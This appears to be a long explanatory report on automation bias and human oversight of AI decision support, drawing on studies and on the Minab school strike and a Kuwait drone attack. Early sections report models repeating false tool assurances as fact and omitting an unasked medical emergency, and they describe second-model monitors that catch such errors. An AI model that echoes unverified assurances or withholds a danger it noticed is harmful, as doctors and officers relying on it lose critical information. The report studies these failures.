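*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested whether models question the output of other software. The models had to decide whether pieces of computer code contained a security flaw. Each piece came in two versions, one with a known flaw and one in which programmers had fixed it. The models also received notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were true, and others were false claims that a safety check was present or missing. The models could check the notes by reading the code. The study covered eleven model configurations and 16,572 answers.

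False assurances did more harm than false warnings. One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the flawed versions when the notes were true and 64% when they were falsely reassuring. In a follow-up with seven newer models, false assurances significantly lowered the detection rates of four, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False warnings did not significantly lower any model's accuracy, and they raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on the fixed versions from 67% to 79%.

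The models' answers suggest why. When warned that a check was missing, the models usually went to the line in question, found the check and rejected the warning. When given an assurance, they tended to repeat it as fact and move on, which resembles automation bias in people. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances.

When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat in a separate step to compare each note with the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and only 2% of the true ones. They then gave the model the results of this check before it made its decision, and its detection rate on new code with false assurances rose from 54% to 66%. A second model, qwen-plus, improved by half as much, which could have been due to chance.

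Simpler remedies did not work reliably. Printing the line of code that contradicted the false note made no difference, which suggests that displaying provenance may not be enough. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify seemed to help a great deal, but most of the benefit disappeared when Liu and Gao tried it on other code.

A file on the clinic would contain similar assurances, such as "confirmed military" or "reviewed last year". If the finding carries over, a model would be more likely to question a note that the site might be civilian than a note that it was not. This is a guess, because Liu and Gao studied only code. Their models, like most people in the automation bias experiments, also had the evidence they needed, whereas nothing in the clinic's file contradicts the label.

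Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, found that models often leave out a danger they weren't asked about. He wrote 64 descriptions of medical scans, each mentioning a lump in the lung and a separate emergency, such as a collapsed lung putting pressure on the heart. When he asked four models for all the important findings, they reported the emergency nearly every time. When he asked for a detailed assessment of the lump, GPT-4o reported the emergency in 8% of cases, and the best of the four models in 53%.

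More capable models were not reliably better. In a smaller set of 24 cases, GPT-5 never mentioned the emergency in its valid answers when asked about the lump, and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly ever did. Claude Opus 4.8 usually did, and it reported the emergency in 96% of cases even when instructed not to mention anything else.

Some of these omissions happen because the model follows its instructions, as when it is told to report only the lump and leaves out the emergency. Shin replies that people do the same in the well-known experiment on which he based the study, where viewers counting basketball passes miss a person in a gorilla suit. Either way, the doctor doesn't learn about the emergency. In the depot example, a model asked only whether a picture fits the category "depot" might describe the lorries and boxes and never mention an ambulance.

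Shin found a remedy similar to Liu and Gao's separate step. He gave a second model the scan description and the first model's report, and asked it to flag any critical finding missing from the report. It found the emergency in all 24 cases that had one. It raised a false alert in 3 of the 24 cases without one, though it never reported a nonexistent emergency. With so few cases, the true catch rate could easily be 90%. The test also used short written descriptions of scans, and other language models judged the answers.

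A second model can also produce mostly false alerts. If 2% of 1,000 cases contained a hidden danger, and the model caught all 20 but also flagged 12% of the rest, it would produce about 138 alerts, and about one in seven would be right. Staff would have much the same reason to ignore them as they have to ignore flags from a simpler check.

In both studies, the decisive fact was in the text the model received. If a record is out of date, a model can't discover the error by reading the record more carefully. A model with access to current maps, recent pictures and the web could search for a school or clinic at the coordinates of every building on a target list, but neither study tested this.

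## Which forms of human review reduce the errors?

Human review reduces errors most reliably when the reviewer has evidence independent of the faulty data. Changing the screen or the order of the steps can affect how readily people accept advice, but often does little to help them tell good advice from bad. To override correctly, a reviewer must check the output, have evidence that reveals the fault, and act on that evidence, and most remedies help with only one of these.

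### Deciding before seeing the advice

People may check a case more carefully if they can't see the machine's answer straight away. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of them wrong. Some workers saw each suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others saw it only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button, methods that psychologists call cognitive forcing.

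When the AI's suggestion was wrong, workers who saw it from the start picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% in the forcing groups. Workers with no AI were right 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

Forcing barely changed accuracy across all the meals, which was 56% without it and 57% with it, probably because it also led people to reject more good suggestions. By a rough calculation from these averages, accuracy on meals where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. If that small fall was real, forcing would have lowered overall accuracy in a test where the AI was wrong on fewer than about a fifth of the meals. The workers also gave the worst ratings to the designs that best protected them from the AI's mistakes.

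Later tests have been less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year students, to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then deliberately lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0% on each following set of ten. In the last ten, the picture of the heartbeat came from a different recording, so the physicians also had a faulty input in front of them. Half of the physicians gave their own answer before seeing the AI's.

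The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. The AI was always wrong by then and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians correctly overrode it 58% of the time. Those who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's did worse (52%) than those who saw the AI's answer first (65%). Their initial answers had not become less accurate, so they had often read the evidence correctly and then abandoned the right answer. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led physicians to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse.

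On the first ten recordings, the physicians made errors 19% of the time, while the AI alone would have made errors 10% of the time. When the AI was wrong at least 40% of the time, the physicians made fewer errors than it did. The AI error rate at which the physicians began to do better therefore lay somewhere between 10% and 40%.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a similar result in psychiatric decisions. In research with 373 participants, three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments of whether patients would become violent. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse. Having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation makes them look at the case, but it doesn't ensure that they keep to their own judgment afterward, and it adds a full human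 judgment to every case.

### Why explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

Explanations are meant to let a reviewer spot bad reasoning. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on 240 people who judged used-car prices. An AI combined a verdict based on the car's photographs with one based on its specifications, and the combined advice was right 75% of the time. Some people saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two verdicts behind it. Half of each group also received explanations in plain language.

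| What people saw | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Combined advice only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Combined advice and both verdicts | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations led people to accept more of the right advice but didn't help them reject the wrong advice. (The small fall in the last column could be chance.) Accuracy rose by about three points because people agreed more often with a system that was usually right. Even the best group was only 67% accurate, while accepting all the advice would have given 75%.

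The explanations described how the AI reached its answer but, as Mishra and colleagues point out, added no new evidence about the car. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people also seem to treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, because studying each one takes effort. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

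Faulty data creates a further difficulty because a wrong decision can have a faithful and entirely consistent explanation. In the meal experiment, the simulated AI erred by failing to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. It then suggested replacing a different ingredient and listed the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour for each substitute. All those figures could be correct even though the suggestion was wrong.

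The same would happen with the depot that has become a clinic. The system might explain that it ranked the building highly because it is a military depot, has heavy traffic and stands near the front line. This accurately describes how the model reached its score, and the reasons support the conclusion. An officer who checks the reasoning for flaws won't find any, and may then trust the recommendation more.

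A better explanation would tell the officer which fact to check. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that every important choice come with the condition that would have changed it. For the clinic, that might be "remove from the list if the building is no longer a depot". The officer still has to check what the building is now used for, but knows that the recommendation depends on that one entry. Lumbroso illustrates the idea with his own software projects and has not tested it in a controlled trial. He cites research on language models in which people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency.

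Confidence displays have a similar weakness. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends showing calibrated probabilities, so that answers given an 80% chance of being right are right about 80% of the time. But one of Buçinca's groups saw the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure, and did no better than people who saw only the explanation. A model can also correctly give a high probability that a busy depot near the front is a good target, yet have no information on whether the building is still a depot. The probability is then correct for that building only if the entry listing it as a depot is correct.

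### Showing the age and source of the data

A date beside the depot entry would give the officer a reason to check it. The date would mainly help the officer suspect an error, because it would not show what the building is now. Experiments on displaying the age of data are hard to find, but CNN reported that commanders set aside warnings about old data before the Minab strike, which suggests that a date may not be enough.

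Showing sources can make reviewers miss more errors if the sources all agree. In the used-car experiment, people who saw both verdicts rejected wrong advice less often. The whole effect came from cases where the verdicts matched, in which the share of wrong advice rejected fell from 37.5% to 25%. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing them made almost no difference. The AI was equally accurate in both situations, so agreement between the verdicts was not evidence that it was right. Both verdicts also came from the same underlying model, so both could contain the same mistake.

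An officer who sees a depot listed in four databases may make the same error. The display would be more useful if it grouped the entries by origin, such as "four databases, one observation, eight years ago". Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and explaining what the conflict means for reliability, though they haven't tested this.

### Warnings and practice on failures

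Warning people that a system makes mistakes takes little effort. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute ran three experiments on medical decisions and found that warnings could reduce how much people picked up an AI's bias. Stating the risk of error seems to work better than giving the equivalent accuracy figure, so Schlicker's physicians might have been more suspicious if they had been told that the AI was wrong in 4% of cases.

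Warning people that the system can be wrong isn't always enough. Skitka's students were warned and still followed most of the wrong instructions. A warning may also just make people reject more advice, both correct and incorrect.

Experiencing an aid's failures in training can change how people check its advice. In a small experiment, *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. The comparison of cadets with civilians is weak evidence about training, because the two groups also differed in many other ways.

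Practice probably works best on the kinds of failure it includes. An officer who has trained on blurred images won't necessarily question a clear photograph with an old label. During exercises, an army could add records it knows are stale to the officers' queue and count how many they catch. If it also counted how many sound records they rejected, it would have override rates for both stale and sound records, which few organisations seem to measure.

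CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends examinations for people who operate decision-support systems in lethal operations, and regular certification for their units. It also recommends that units record system flaws and user mistakes. The examinations would need to include faulty data, because an officer's performance on good data is a poor guide to how they handle bad data.

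### A second reviewer with separate evidence

A second reviewer can reduce errors if they judge the case without seeing the machine's answer. Berger and colleagues tested a tie-break procedure in which accuracy was about 4.5 points higher than when one person received the AI's advice. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

The procedure did 10.4 points better than giving people advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points worse when it was wrong. By these figures, it would lose its advantage if the AI were wrong in about 47% of cases. It is therefore useful with a sound system but a poor defence against faulty data. If the first reviewer makes the same mistake as the AI, their answers match, so nobody reviews the case again.

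Breast screening programmes already use two readers for each scan, so they can test replacing one with an AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if an AI had made that reading as if a person had. Radiologists were apparently more willing to contradict a machine than a colleague. Reading with the AI still had lower final accuracy, 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms at the researchers' chosen setting.

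The same paper cites a trial by Dembrower and colleagues in which an AI replaced the second radiologist. This halved the number of independent human readings and found about as many cancers, but 38% more cases went to further discussion.

A second reviewer helps mainly when they can see something the first could not. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, notes that a further reader can correct an AI's error only if the human readers don't share it. For the clinic, one officer could study the photograph without its label while another telephones the town.

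### Fewer cases for each reviewer

Limiting caseloads gives people time to check and look for evidence. *Offloading Score* (2026), a paper on measuring how much people rely on AI, cites seven studies as robust evidence that time pressure increases reliance on outside tools. The results of Rosbach's pathology experiment were less clear.

Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to get better evidence, and that can require many more reviewers. An officer with 40 items in an eight-hour shift has 12 minutes for each. If a proper check takes half an hour of phone calls, the same officer can handle only 16 items, and the army needs two and a half times as many officers. Limiting caseloads so that officers have 20 minutes per item, but still see only the same screen, would also require more officers and might catch hardly any more errors.

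Sending people only the doubtful cases takes less of their time, and the earlier calculation showed that it can lead reviewers to remove errors where they would otherwise add them. The risk is that errors in the unflagged cases go unnoticed. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes software that marked scans as normal in radiologists' worklists before the radiologists had read them. Some radiologists went through all the "normal" scans one after another in a view designed for faster reading, then switched to different software for the rest. Radiologists still read every scan, but they may have looked more quickly at cancers marked as normal.

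An organisation can limit this risk by also sending reviewers a random sample of unflagged cases. Reviewers would catch few errors this way, but the organisation could estimate how many faults the flags miss. If 1,000 unflagged records contained 20 stale ones, a sample of 100 would contain about two. Reviewers would need fresh evidence to find them.

### Green's case against mandated oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that governments should not treat human review as a safeguard until someone shows that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some emphasized that staff could override the algorithm's output, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful".

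Green's first objection is that people mostly can't do what policies requiring human review ask of them. They follow wrong advice, reject correct advice, and often make decisions less fair when they override the system. Organizations can also easily satisfy a ban on fully automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Policies offer explanations and training as ways to make review meaningful, but both have a weak record.

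His second objection is that the policies do harm even when nobody intends it. A promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a system that would otherwise be unacceptable. When the system fails, the agency can blame the reviewer, who had little chance of catching the error. In the depot example, the officer's signature would make the process look careful and the officer the obvious person to blame. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, likewise warns that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security.

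Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and to produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it. Michigan would have had difficulty producing that evidence for its fraud system, because reviewers who saw only averaged wages could not have shown that they caught the errors.

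### When review does work

The main reply to Green is that many failures come from giving reviewers an impossible job. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians had a much more manageable job. Each saw six simulated patients in a mock hospital ward, with a mannequin to examine, a chart, a monitor and a nurse. The physicians chose drug doses, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their choices. They could stop the AI's dose and had no time pressure. For two of the six patients, the AI recommended a dangerously high or low dose.

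The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. The nurse, who was following a script, changed their minds in only 5% of attempts. Eye-tracking showed that the physicians looked longer at unsafe recommendations but didn't go back to the chart or monitor, which suggests they compared the advice with a conclusion they had already reached. They had also heard that nobody had tested the AI on live patients, which may explain why deciding first worked better for them than for Schlicker's physicians.

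The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, which puts the break-even point at about 26%. If only 2% of recommendations were unsafe, then in 1,000 cases the physicians would let through about 3 unsafe doses and stop 284 safe ones. Many of those stops would do little harm, because there is often more than one safe dose and the physician would usually prescribe another. At that 2% rate, review would be worth having if an unsafe dose did more than 17 times as much harm as stopping a safe one. Most people would accept that for a dose that might kill. However, the unsafe doses were extreme, and physicians would probably catch fewer subtle errors.

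*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) offers some support. It describes people who used an AI to check whether cases qualified for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not answered a lawsuit. They accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from the right ones than they lost from the wrong ones. Staff at the Allegheny hotline, who had the caller's account and the original records, also did fairly well.

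These results are consistent with Green's proposal, since each comes from measuring whether review worked, but they count against the idea that people are bound to fail at it. Giving reviewers evidence, time and authority is expensive, though, and an agency that buys software to save on staff may not want to spend the money.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias, although awareness alone did little to help Skitka's students.

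For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can exempt police and border agencies. Even without an exemption, two people who compare the same photographs could both mistake a lookalike for the suspect.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

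The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is the main U.S. military policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires these weapons to allow commanders and operators appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Kahn explains that this wording deliberately avoids requiring direct human control in every case. For example, Navy pilots must keep their hands off the stick during an F/A-18's catapult launch from a carrier, because the computer sets the angle more safely than they can.

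The directive covers weapons, so software that only recommends targets falls outside it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, call this a critical gap because such software shapes the decision before a person sees it. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive, name one accountable person for each attack that uses AI to find or recommend targets, and require careful human review at every stage of targeting. They also warn that outdated data can pass into decisions to use force. Yet none of their recommendations specifically requires anyone to confirm that a record is current, so several reviewers could carefully check the same outdated record and all reach the same wrong answer.

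The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 countries have endorsed, calls on states to train people who use or approve military AI systems to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. It also says that defence staff should be able to audit the systems' data sources. The declaration is not legally binding, and its audit provision does not require staff to check a source before an attack.

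The AI Act comes closest to a rule on inputs. It requires companies to meet quality standards for training data, and organisations that use a high-risk system must make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for its purpose. A set of records can meet that standard as a whole and still contain an entry that went out of date years ago. EU data protection law is stricter about individual records and requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. That would help a benefits claimant whose file was wrong, but it does not apply to records that describe only a building.

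The American military's targeting manual goes further than any of these rules. It requires current data, and if officers had followed that requirement at Minab, they would have had to find out what the building was, whatever the software recommended.

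## Does "technical failure" hide where the error began?

Calling a bad decision a technical failure often hides where the error began, because the phrase usually describes only the last thing that went wrong. People may use it honestly before they know the cause, but an organisation that repairs only the last fault leaves the earlier one in place. "Bad data" is usually closer to the origin, but it can also hide an earlier decision, such as a commander's choice to use old records without rechecking them.

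### Four explanations and one test

After a bad decision, people usually blame the device, the algorithm, the operator or the data. Investigators can test each explanation by asking whether the outcome would have changed if that element alone had been sound. Courts use a similar test to decide whether someone's act caused an injury.

In the depot example, a better camera would have changed nothing, because the drone's photograph was already accurate. A better model would still have given a high score to a busy depot near the front. A correct database entry would almost certainly have prevented the strike, and a phone call from the officer to the town probably would have too. The wrong entry and the officer's failure to call therefore both pass the test as explanations.

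A working sensor would probably have saved Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX. So would software that compared both sensors, or a crew that cut power to the stabilizer trim motor early enough. People who argue over whether a human or a machine caused an accident often assume that it can't have been both.

The answers depend on what counts as a sound model. The model did its job if it only had to rank targets, but a sound model would have spared the clinic if the job included rejecting records that nobody had checked for years. Investigators can avoid inventing a standard afterwards by applying what the organisation's manuals, contracts and training required at the time.

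The test can also find no cause when two faults are each enough to produce the harm. Suppose the database lists the clinic as a depot, and the model would also have mistaken it for one because of its flat roof and lorries. Correcting either fault alone leaves the other in place, so neither seems to make a difference, although correcting both would have saved the clinic. Investigators therefore need to try corrections in pairs as well as one at a time.

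An element can pass the test without being blameworthy or the best thing to fix. An officer with twelve minutes per item may have had no time to phone anybody. Suppose ten such officers each approve ten wrong strikes a year. Replacing one of them with a perfect reviewer would prevent ten of the 100 wrong strikes, while a rule that blocks old records might prevent 70.

### The argument step by step

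The argument that "technical failure" conceals earlier problems has four premises:

1. Many bad decisions begin with earlier choices about data, purchasing or staffing.
2. People usually notice the fault later, in a device, a piece of software or an operator's action.
3. Investigators look for causes, and managers pay for repairs, where the first description points.
4. The people who made the earlier choices often influence that description.

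If these are true, the earlier fault remains and causes more bad decisions. This can happen without concealment, because an honest mistake about the cause also leaves the fault in place. The influence of the people who made the earlier choices matters more for deciding who is to blame.

For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for purposes such as health care and farming in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", the paper's term for an early data problem that causes growing harm at later stages. One interviewee described how a drop of oil or water could blur an image and cause a model to wrongly detect cancer. Problems with physical causes like this sometimes took two or three years to appear, usually after the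 system was in use. By then, someone looking at a wrong output would naturally suspect the model.

The 92% is the share of people who had ever had such a problem, so it doesn't show what share of AI failures begin with data. The interviews also date from 2020, before most developers started building on large general-purpose models. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan's *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (2022) found that developers often blamed poor data on the field workers who collected it, and described them as lazy or dishonest. A team can therefore trace a fault to the data and still miss its cause, such as workers having too little time or a badly designed form.

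Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a similar argument about military software in *Machine Failing* (2024). He traces military accidents back to how armed forces buy software, while researchers usually explain them by the technology's complexity or its users' safety habits. He argues that developers who work for years to a fixed specification, with little contact with users, produce displays and controls that confuse operators in an emergency. His cases include the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns.

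Another of his cases, the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with a tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors, shows why the test is useful. The crew reported a loss of steering, which sounds like a broken device, but the steering worked. Sailors had unintentionally passed control to another console through a touchscreen system they did not understand well. More reliable steering gear would not have changed the outcome, but clearer controls or better training probably would have. The captain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The NTSB later found that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which led to inadequate training and procedures, and the Navy decided to bring back physical throttles.

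Ding contrasts these accidents with the 2021 airlift from Kabul, when developers who worked closely with military planners quickly repaired overloaded planning software. The comparison is helpful but limited, because planning flights differs from identifying aircraft while under attack, and armed forces have bought many systems in the older way without a famous accident.

### The moral crumple zone

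The captain of the McCain had real responsibilities, but operators can also take the blame for systems they barely control. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, called this the "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

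One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a control-room light suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators then cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes. A presidential commission agreed that their actions had made the accident much worse, but it also criticised their training, the design of the control room and the regulator. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, and nobody had passed a clear warning to the operators in Pennsylvania.

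With a correct indicator, the operators would probably have acted differently. Operators can still be at fault under Elish's idea, and the test can help identify when they are. Someone who had evidence, time and authority could have changed the outcome by doing the job well, while someone who had only a false indicator light would have needed unusual luck or insight.

Blaming the machine, like blaming the nearest person, leaves out the people who bought the system, maintained its records or set the pace of work. In *Don't blame AI for the Iran school bombing*, a pair of letters to the Guardian, Lawton and Mellor write that the phrase "AI error" "quietly removes the human subject from the sentence".

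### When the technical explanation is right

Some failures are technical. Sunlight on clouds set off a false alarm from Soviet satellites in 1983, and a part can break without anyone having been careless. There is also nearly always an earlier choice that would have changed the outcome, such as buying a different part, so the claim that a failure began with an earlier human error can become impossible to disprove. Such a claim should therefore identify someone who had the relevant information at the time and a practical alternative they could have chosen.

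Another objection is that early statements are often wrong because officials don't yet know what happened. In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. Early accounts held that air defences had mistaken it for a returning American drone. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* reported a week later that the military's first assessment pointed instead to a drone flying too low to be detected, at a base with no weapon that could shoot one down. According to KJLH's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*, a later internal investigation found that the regional Army command had turned down a request for more air defences months before the attack, a refusal the early accounts had missed.

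KNKT's investigators also looked well beyond the first technical explanation and traced a 737 MAX sensor fault to a switch at an American repair firm. A wrong first description therefore does less harm when someone with time and access keeps investigating.

Ignorance explains some but not all of the official silence about Minab. In March, The New York Times reported that investigators did not yet fully understand how the outdated data had reached Centcom. More than 120 days after the strike, The Associated Press reported that the military had known almost immediately that the school site had been hit. The two reports are compatible, since officials can know what they hit long before they know the cause. Ignorance of the cause is a weaker explanation for silence after April, when Centcom received the investigator's findings.

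### Who or what was to blame for Minab?

Headlines about the strike have given opposite accounts of whether AI was to blame. The title of a Malayalam article in the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026) calls AI a villain and attributes the mistake to Maven. Erfan (2026) titled a partisan newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the Pentagon had published no such finding, and his opening paragraph also blames outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Semafor had earlier run the headline "Humans — not AI – are to blame".

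The test gives a more useful answer than any of these, though parts of it are uncertain until the Pentagon publishes its findings.

| Element | What a sound version would have done | Would the strike probably have been prevented? |
|---|---|---|
| Device | The missiles hit the coordinates they received | No, they apparently did |
| Algorithm | Maven processed the listed targets without error | No, unless its job included checking old records |
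| Operator | Reviewers compared the site with a current picture | Yes |
| Data | The database listed the building as a school | Yes |

The evidence on whether the missiles missed comes partly from outsiders. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge, said in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) that they had almost certainly hit the coordinates they were given. The evidence on the data is stronger, since military experts told Semafor that Centcom would have removed the site from its target list if anyone had identified it as a school.

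Both kinds of headline therefore leave something out. Maven did not create the old label, but Just Security suggests that software of this kind may have "laundered" it by passing it along with a false appearance of analytical confidence. If so, the software made the data error harder to notice. Semafor's article argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, because an internet search could have found the school. That is a good reason to run such a search, but the military already had a system that used AI and apparently did not use it to check the site this way.

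More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether AI had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. Even if both answers were yes, they would not explain why the record was wrong. Kevin T. Baker argues, in an essay summarised by Longreads (2026), that asking whether Claude chose the school distracts from the human decision to shorten the time between finding a target and destroying it.

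Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). He is very likely right, since nobody has reported that Maven ordered the attack. But that person may have had the least chance of finding the error, and would then be an obvious person to blame, as in Elish's crumple zone.

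Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data. That may accurately describe its contract, but it doesn't settle whether an army should use targeting software that lacks a check on that data. According to a source cited by Hindustan Times, Palantir built new tools after the attack to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. So a check was possible within months, though this doesn't prove that anyone had asked for one before. American courts generally don't accept repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly because companies might otherwise avoid making them.

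### When "bad data" hides a choice

"Outdated intelligence" fits the known facts about Minab better than "AI error" does, but it also omits the people involved. A record can go out of date without anyone doing anything, but it leads to a strike only if someone uses it.

Several choices may lie behind the phrase "technical failure". One was what the DIA, which supplied the label, chose to prioritize. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy had not historically been a top priority for the agency, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea. That may have been sensible for years, because an agency can't keep every record equally up to date. The risk from outdated records rose when President Trump made Iran's navy a main target of the war. The campaign's planners needed to ask which records the agency had neglected, even if the neglect had been reasonable before.

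Commanders may also have chosen to skip revalidation, a fresh check that a listed target is still a military one. If CNN's sources are right that commanders approved strikes despite warnings about old records, the commanders knew they might be wrong and accepted the risk. If the school's entry carried such a warning, an order to recheck it against a current picture would probably also have prevented the strike. Bad data and a skipped check would then both explain the strike, but only the skipped check would be a decision that a commander could make differently next time.

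Skipping a check can be defensible. A commander might judge that two days of rechecking would give enemy missile crews time to move, and that more people would die than if the check were skipped. An investigator can assess that judgment only if the commander wrote down the reasons, the number of old records and the expected delay; otherwise it is hard to tell whether the commander weighed the risk or acted in haste.

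The search for someone to punish may also lead to the wrong person. Just Security argues that a charge of dereliction of duty would be more realistic than one of war crimes, if investigators can show that a particular person failed to update the data. But the analyst who noticed the change in 2019 recorded it, in a tool that was not connected to the official database. The people who left the tool unconnected may be much harder to identify than the person whose name is on the last edit.

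### The drone at Port Shuaiba

A second case from the same war involves a sensor, though nobody has reported that an AI decision system was involved. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, killing six soldiers and wounding more than 30. The Associated Press obtained the Army's investigation report in December. According to its account, carried in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait*, the Army concluded that radar had not detected the drone and that "every effort" had been made to prevent deaths.

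The soldiers had been in bunkers since 7 a.m. At about 9:38 a loudspeaker announced the "all clear", and they took off their protective gear. About 20 minutes later the drone came through the roof, and no alarm had sounded. In this report's terms, the radar left a gap in the data, and the soldiers had no reason to doubt that the lack of an alarm meant they were safe.

The technical explanation has some support. Hindustan Times' *US sensors failed to detect jet-powered Iranian drone that killed 6 servicemen* describes a jet-powered drone that dived almost vertically and was faster than the propeller-driven kind American troops usually met. News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026) reports that military briefers told the families the drone used new technology that was "undetectable" at the time. However, Russian forces had already used jet-powered versions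 in Ukraine, so the drone was less new than the briefing implied.

Soldiers described earlier problems in sworn statements that the Army included in the same report. WSOC-TV's *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* gives several examples. Soldiers had asked for a counter-drone system but were told it was "not a priority" for the port. The Army refused a request for overhead cover because another site needed the materials more. The night before the attack, soldiers saw small drones hovering over the port, apparently watching how they responded to alarms.

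The choice of port depended on an intelligence judgment. KJLH, carrying ABC News's account, reports that the Army moved troops there because intelligence suggested that Iran was unlikely to attack it. But CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* cites soldiers who said that, before the war, they had seen intelligence that put the site on an Iranian target list. If both assessments existed, investigators need to find out who had seen the second one when the Army chose the port.

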